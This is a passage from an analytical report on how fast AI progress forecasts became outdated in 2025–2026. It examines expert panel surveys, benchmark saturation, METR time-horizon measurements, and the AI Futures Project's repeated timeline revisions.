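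However, scores rose much more in 2025, which made them harder to forecast. The share of the actual rise that forecasters expected is therefore a fairer measure. They expected 13% of the rise on MATH in 2022. In 2025, they expected 57% of the rise on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 98% on FrontierMath and more than 100% on SWE-Bench Verified, measured from the scores at the start of the survey. No 2025 median was as far off by this measure as the MATH forecast.

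Better extrapolation probably explains much of this. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 using their fitted curves and no information about companies' plans. For well-tuned systems, they predicted 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, close to the survey medians of 88% and 62%. Their RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was much too low, but it applied only to lightly tuned systems.

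The 2025 forecasters also had better trends to extrapolate. In 2021, MATH scores were near the bottom of their curve, and there were few results from which to judge how fast they would rise. By January 2025, SWE-Bench Verified scores were well past the middle of their curve, and o3 had just shown that FrontierMath was within reach. People had also learned from the first contest, and one participant in the 2022 tournament cited the MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress.

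The survey attracted people who expected AI to advance quickly, and their forecasts will look accurate in any year when it does. This may not be the main reason for their success, because those who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, although the difference could be chance. Familiarity with AI may matter more than optimism about it, which would fit the specialists' lead over the superforecasters on the 2022 AI questions.

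Luck also helped, as when errors on FrontierMath offset each other. The OSWorld result is less reliable too, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so the first and last scores come from rather different tests. The same few models set the records on several benchmarks, so the five results are not independent. The results are encouraging for one-year forecasts when a clear trend exists, but they are too little evidence to expect errors this small every year.

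### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. The questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Some of them can't be settled until the year is over.

In mid-January 2026, Cotra made forecasts for the year that included AI models' time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model can complete with a given success rate. The evaluation organization METR had measured 4 hours 49 minutes for the best model at a 50% success rate, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March, less than two months after she made it.

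She had also named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of mastering in 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI systems had solved every problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, including the hardest, and had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests. She was unsure whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, which she had put among the easier tasks.

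Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was very uneven, with mathematics far ahead of her forecasts and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She made this assessment before the Navier–Stokes proof in September. She notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her results may overstate how quickly forecasts about messier work go out of date.

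### How long a benchmark stays useful

A forecast can also outlast the benchmark it is about. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation in 60 language benchmarks by how hard it is to tell the top models apart. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, R, and calculate

saturation index = e^(−R²).

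The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

That count depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a 400-question test has a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88%. Its saturation index is 0.96 (very high) if it is counted as 20 questions, but 0.44 (moderate) if it is counted as 400. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

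A high index does not always mean that AI has mastered the task, because the index can also be high when the top models all do equally badly. The researchers call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference either, but only four benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated because they can detect smaller differences between models.

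Some of the newest benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, were meant to be hard enough to last. It consists of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the rise probably came from the new model's ability to use tools, which the early models lacked. The benchmark's makers have also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it by October 2026, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis.

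The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index is far from saturated, since leading models still differ by about 20 percentage points.

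An S-curve through the two scores, 2.5% and 41.3%, would reach about 95% by late 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast. Leaving out one model, Claude Fable 5.2, lowers the forecast by 22 points, to 73%.

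## A monthly expert panel whose short-range forecasts were overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts about once a month, so it can show when during the year they went out of date, which an annual survey can't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also organized the 2022 persuasion tournament, started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028.

### How the panel works

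Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, panelists give a middle forecast, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, almost three times as long as the AI Impacts questionnaire was expected to take. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

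The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4%. People with ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results.

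The panel meets monthly but updates its forecasts less often. Most surveys cover a new subject, such as scientific research, robotics or the economy, so a forecast can stay in use for a long time before anyone asks the question again. The institute first repeated a question in the eighth survey.

### The first repeated question

That question asks how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answer on the writer Nate Silver's ten-level "technological Richter scale". Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), and agriculture is at level 9 (technology of the millennium). Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level.

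The panel first answered in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
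| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the same people answered twice, these are true revisions, unlike the changes between the AI Impacts surveys. After nine months, 74% of participants were within one level of their first answer, while 15% had moved up and 11% had moved down by more than a level. Many of the individual changes cancelled out, so a planner who relied on one expert had more reason to ask again than one who relied on the average.

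The average forecast had lost little value by the squared-revision measure. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, experts in 2025 gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040. In 2026 they gave it 70%, which implies a staleness loss of about 0.005. For level 9 or above, the chance rose from 32% to 35%, a loss of 0.001. Both losses are below the example limit of 0.01 used earlier. These percentages come from everyone who answered each survey, so the comparison is less exact than the one in the table.

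A change of 0.20 may also be larger than it looks, because the scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 would mean about 60% more impact, and a rise of 0.39 would mean almost two and a half times as much.

### Forecasts that AI passed early

The panel's forecasts of specific abilities went out of date much faster. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for three measures. The outcomes come from the institute and from a forecast review published in October 2026 by Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

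| Measure | When experts answered | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 31% by end of 2025 | About 40% by end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 55% by end of 2027 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% by end of 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
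| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts started from a best score of 19%, set in April 2025. By August, Google's Gemini 2.5 had scored 29%, so AI had already gained ten of the twelve points that experts expected for the whole year. The score at the end of the year was still just inside the median expert's range of 23% to 41%. The equivalent ranges were 38% to 70% for 2027 and 52% to 93% for 2030, and AI had passed the top of both by September 2026. Checking the panel's accuracy after the first deadline would have given little warning of how badly the later forecasts would do.

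The panel's forecast for 2025 was also less accurate than one that AI Digest's readers had made for the same date about six months earlier. The readers forecast 40%, which was almost exactly right, though partly by luck.

Some of the early rise on FrontierMath may have come from ability that models already had. One panelist thought o3 or o4-mini might get "well over 30%" if testers gave them much more computing power. Such existing ability would not easily explain the rise from 40% to 94% in about nine months. An S-curve through the scores for April and December 2025 gives about 67% for September 2026, so progress was probably faster in 2026 than in 2025.

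### Five problems out of fifteen

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In the fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% within a few weeks.

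A comment below the institute's post makes this result look less dramatic. According to the comment, the hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2 solved five of them, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The site also changes its problems regularly, and the institute will use the highest score on any set, so one unusually easy set is enough to raise the final figure.

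Todd gives a different score, 53% by the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems, that would be eight correct answers instead of five, so the two scores may differ by three problems or come from different sets. Both are well above the 14% that experts expected for a year later.

If the score did reach 53% by the end of December, the model that achieved it almost certainly existed while the panel was answering. In that case, the experts were wrong partly because they didn't know what AI companies had already built. More frequent surveys would have helped only after a company released the model or somebody tested it.

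### Eighteen days after the survey opened

The time horizon forecast is the clearest case of late measurement. Respondents to the eighth survey forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

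On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's forecast and was 84% of the way from the starting figure to the experts' forecast. The survey stayed open for another three days, so some panelists may have seen the result before they answered.

Very little of that jump can have come from progress in those 18 days, since a model like Mythos takes months to develop. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model some time after release and doesn't measure some models at all. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, presumably because he counts from when the model appeared.

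The delay explains why AI got so close to the forecast so soon, but it doesn't make the forecast good. If METR always published a month late, its figures would show the same growth a month later. The experts expected the horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3 over the rest of the year. If they had started from 3.1 hours instead of 1.5, the same growth would have given them a forecast of 7 hours.

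The experts also expected slow growth. Their forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique of METR's work, puts the trend at a doubling about every four months. At that rate, even the old starting figure of 1.5 hours would have grown to more than 6 hours by the end of the year, assuming the 80% horizon follows the same trend as METR's main measure. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

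Another answer implied a sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours by 2030 means one doubling every two or three years. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from the Mythos result to 8 hours in about six months. The superforecasters' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

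METR's figures are uncertain because the best models now complete most of its tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a mistake in the calculations lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. If a similar correction lowered only the Mythos figure, it would fall to about 2.5 hours, which would close only half the gap to the experts' forecast. According to the statistical critique, the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. An error that large would matter a lot to anyone deciding what work to give an AI model. It would matter less for the panel, whose question depends on METR's published figure, and it would not affect the growth rate if the factor were the same for every model.

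### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that people who had read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

The panel's reports only partly support this ranking. The public did forecast less progress than the experts on all the measures above for which the institute reports both. But superforecasters gave much the same FrontierMath forecasts as experts and slightly higher ones for time horizons. Todd's rule for company leaders is also generous, because it lets a forecast take up to three times as long as promised to come true. In December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence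 by the end of 2025. Under Todd's rule, he would have until the end of 2027.

Todd may have overstated one of the forecasting mistakes he openly admits. He writes that he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. But Murphy and colleagues asked for scores on 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his 32% was probably for the end of 2025. If so, his forecast was about 8 points too low, not more than 60.

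Revenue also grew faster than forecast. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may prove too high.

The forecasts of AI use at work also look too low, but this may be because the panelists were given a starting figure that was too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown panelists a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied 4.1% for about the same period. The forecasters expected use to double, but the revised figures suggest it grew by only about 40%. If they had predicted a doubling from the revised starting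 figure, their forecast would have been too high.

Todd blames his early errors on two habits. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although doubling from 10% to 20% is as natural after doubling from 2% to 4% as gaining 2 points is after steady 2-point gains. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. As with the solar projections, new data were not enough without a change of method.

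### Why did the 2040 forecast change so little?

AI had beaten several forecasts by years, yet the panel only slightly revised its estimate of AI's long-term impact, and most panelists gave nearly the same answer about 2040 as before. This could be a sign of inertia.

The size of the revision doesn't prove this. A forecast that starts at 32%, such as the experts' chance of level 9 or above, has a movement budget of about 0.22. If that movement were spread evenly until the end of 2040, the typical change over nine months would be 10 percentage points. The actual change was 3 points, which would be fairly common even for a perfectly rational forecaster, and an average of many people's forecasts tends to move less than one person's.

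Forecasters may also have good reason to think that benchmarks reveal little about AI's effect on society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades. It cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

Self-driving taxis show how a technology's use can lag behind its abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member explains that an accident could lead to new rules and a year without growth. He expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. The economy has also behaved much as the cautious forecasters expected so far. Todd notes that AI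 had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026.

But doubts about whether benchmarks matter can't explain why the panel mispredicted the scores. A forecaster who considers FrontierMath irrelevant to society could still expect a high score on it. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers are paying for something they find useful.

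The same survey asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires an AI system to outperform 90% of professionals on almost all non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the question is about what AI can do at work, not how widely it is used, slow adoption is a weaker reason for a late date. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which it has an even chance of happening is closer to 2057. The institute had not asked this question before, so the answers can't show whether experts had brought their dates forward.

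The panel also answered the repeated question before FrontierMath scores reached 94% and before the Navier–Stokes proof. In 2025 the median expert had given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A constant annual chance would imply only about 6% for the first year. Asking about AI's impact again after September 2026 would be a better test of inertia than comparing the answers from 2025 and spring 2026.

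So far, the panel seems to have underestimated the speed of technical progress, but its caution about economic effects may be justified. Someone planning for new AI abilities should have replaced the panel's forecasts within months, but the panel's current view of AI's overall impact is still close to its 2025 forecast, made nine months earlier.

### The dispute over slow and rapid progress

Another question from the first survey caused trouble because the institute reported the results in terms that didn't match the question's wording. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. In the first version of the report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

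The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows that a panelist's answer to this question can differ greatly from the chance she gives to rapid progress. For example, a panelist might believe that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, that 49 of 57 panelists will choose "rapid" if it does, and that 13 will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two cases weighted by their chances, which is more than a third of the panel. If the institute scored absolute error instead, her best answer would be 13 panelists, or less than a quarter.

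The report's footnote described yet another version, about the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". If the same person thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognizing rapid progress and a 20% chance of wrongly seeing it, she should answer

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenarios were several pages long. titotal therefore doubts that anyone can tell what the 23% means.

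The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended asking about the panel's future vote because they can score the answer, while people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also said the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the other results stand, but recommends asking directly for the chance of rapid progress and adding separate questions that can be scored.

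Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until 2032. A panelist who expected less had no lower scenario to choose, so the question may have encouraged people to expect more progress.

The correction fixed the description but couldn't recover what people had meant. If the institute now asks directly for the chance of rapid progress and gets 40%, nobody will be able to say that the forecast rose by 17 points. The AGI question in the eighth survey is clearer because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but the answer still depends on how well the panelist thinks the panel will judge.

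### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

The ninth and tenth surveys, which ran from May to July 2026, used different speeds of AI progress in another way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chances of catastrophes and other harms, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. For example, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow by 2030, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

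Conditional forecasts like these may stay useful for longer. When AI advances faster than expected, a planner can raise the chance of rapid progress without asking experts about malaria again. With a 20% chance of rapid progress and an 80% chance of slow progress, the weighted forecast is 1.42 million deaths. If the chance of rapid progress rises to 50%, the forecast falls to about 1.08 million. This calculation is rough because it leaves out moderate progress and treats the experts' medians as averages. News about health care would still make the forecasts out of date.

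In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts that AI models redo every week. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how several models search the web, read sources and estimate the chances of catastrophic events. Weekly forecasts will rarely be out of date, but they will still be wrong if the models share a mistaken assumption.

Very small risks also need a different measure of staleness. In the ninth survey, experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If that estimate rose tenfold to 3%, the squared revision would be only 0.0007. A planner who waited for a staleness loss of 0.01 would keep using the old figure until the estimate passed 10%.

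## A group that revises its AI timelines every few months

The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies' own engineers and researchers. It published four sets of dates between December 2025 and November 2026 and usually explained its revisions, so its record can show why forecasts change, which the surveys of AI researchers can't. For most of that year, the group's main evidence was METR's measurements of time horizons.

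### How METR measures time horizons

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks. It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because models succeed more often on shorter tasks. Both horizons are measured in the time people take to do the tasks, not the time the AI takes.

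*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, estimates the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It reports that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

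In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table shows the doubling times in days.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row didn't change partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, progress looks faster mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models themselves hadn't changed. The commonly quoted doubling time of four months is close to the figure for models released since 2023.

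### What a wrong doubling time does to a forecast

Suppose the true doubling time is four months and a forecaster uses seven. After t months, her forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/7) = 2^(3t/28).

The factor reaches two after about 9.3 months and four after about 18.7. Going from a five-hour time horizon to 160 hours, about a working month, takes five doublings. She would expect that to take 35 months, but it would take 20.

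Updating the starting point doesn't correct a wrong growth rate, as the solar projections showed. If she used METR's newest measurement every quarter but still assumed a seven-month doubling time, each of her twelve-month forecasts would be too low by a factor of 2.4.

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, is wide enough to have a similar effect. If two forecasters started from the same horizon but used opposite ends of that interval, their forecasts would differ by a factor of two after ten and a half months.

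The horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With a four-month doubling time, an error that size would move the date of any milestone by about five months.

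METR's measurements are particularly weak for long tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. It put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval covers more than a year of progress at the four-month doubling rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

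### AI 2027 and the later dates that followed

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating all coding at a leading company in early 2027. AI then speeds up AI research so much that within about a year it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task.

The scenario's dates were already a little old when it came out. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that the first version dates from early 2024, when 2027 was roughly the median forecast of the lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but rewriting the scenario around a new date would have been a lot of work. The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

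In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model with later dates. Its first milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which would push the dates later.

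Several newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed his prediction of doom. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that the articles had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The most likely year and the median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. For example, Lifland later gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070, so his most likely year would be well before his median. The articles had therefore exaggerated the change, although the forecast dates had moved later. The group also said it had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

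### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) concludes that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot by subject. In the scenario, the best SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so it rose only a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.

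Time horizons were on schedule or well behind, depending on which of the authors' forecasts they were compared with. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The overall grade also depended on weighting. It would have been 75% if each prediction, rather than each category, had counted equally.

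The scenario's rapid improvement begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65), which moves the start to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the whole period somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

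By July, newer data had raised the grade from 65% to about 75%, so the scenario was still too fast, but by less than the first grade had indicated. By the same calculation, that rise moves the start of the rapid improvement about four months earlier. In August the group put the grade at 70 to 90%.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group gave four main reasons. It had switched to METR's new tasks and added several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed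 him.

A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered for Kokotajlo. Suppose the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years would take 12 doublings, or 66 months at his old rate and 48 at his new one. Lowering the requirement to one year would save another six months. The faster doubling time would account for about three-quarters of the total change of 24 months, and the lower requirement for the rest. The group's model is more complicated because it lets growth speed up, and his actual median moved by only about 16 months.

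In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland's about six months earlier, to January 2030. Halstead gave January 2029.

The bigger change was in their methods. They had become unhappy with relying on time horizons because nobody knew what length of task, if any, would amount to full automation. They added forecasts from revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25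 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found "somewhat encouraging". But the uplift result depends heavily on its starting figure. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees had reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

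### METR's report on Anthropic

The August forecast was less than three months old when METR published evidence that changed it. METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

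METR's main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's score on it had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR calculated that the rate had increased by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

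METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would be raising the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times its old level. The AI Futures Project used 1.7. With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model they would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, which might raise the figure to about ten. Anthropic's employees reported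 a speedup of about 12 times.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the support for the 80% figure, because it could help competitors. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it doesn't know how well the benchmarks reflect messier work.

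The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of training. This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies combined. It would also mean the acceleration was a one-time gain, rather than the result of better AI continually speeding up AI research.

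### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that companies didn't deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

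The new evidence pointed to a larger speedup than their model had forecast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November at less than 4%. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, that forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

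Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, so the August forecast may have been out of date for several weeks before the group revised it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the change was under way even earlier. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration.

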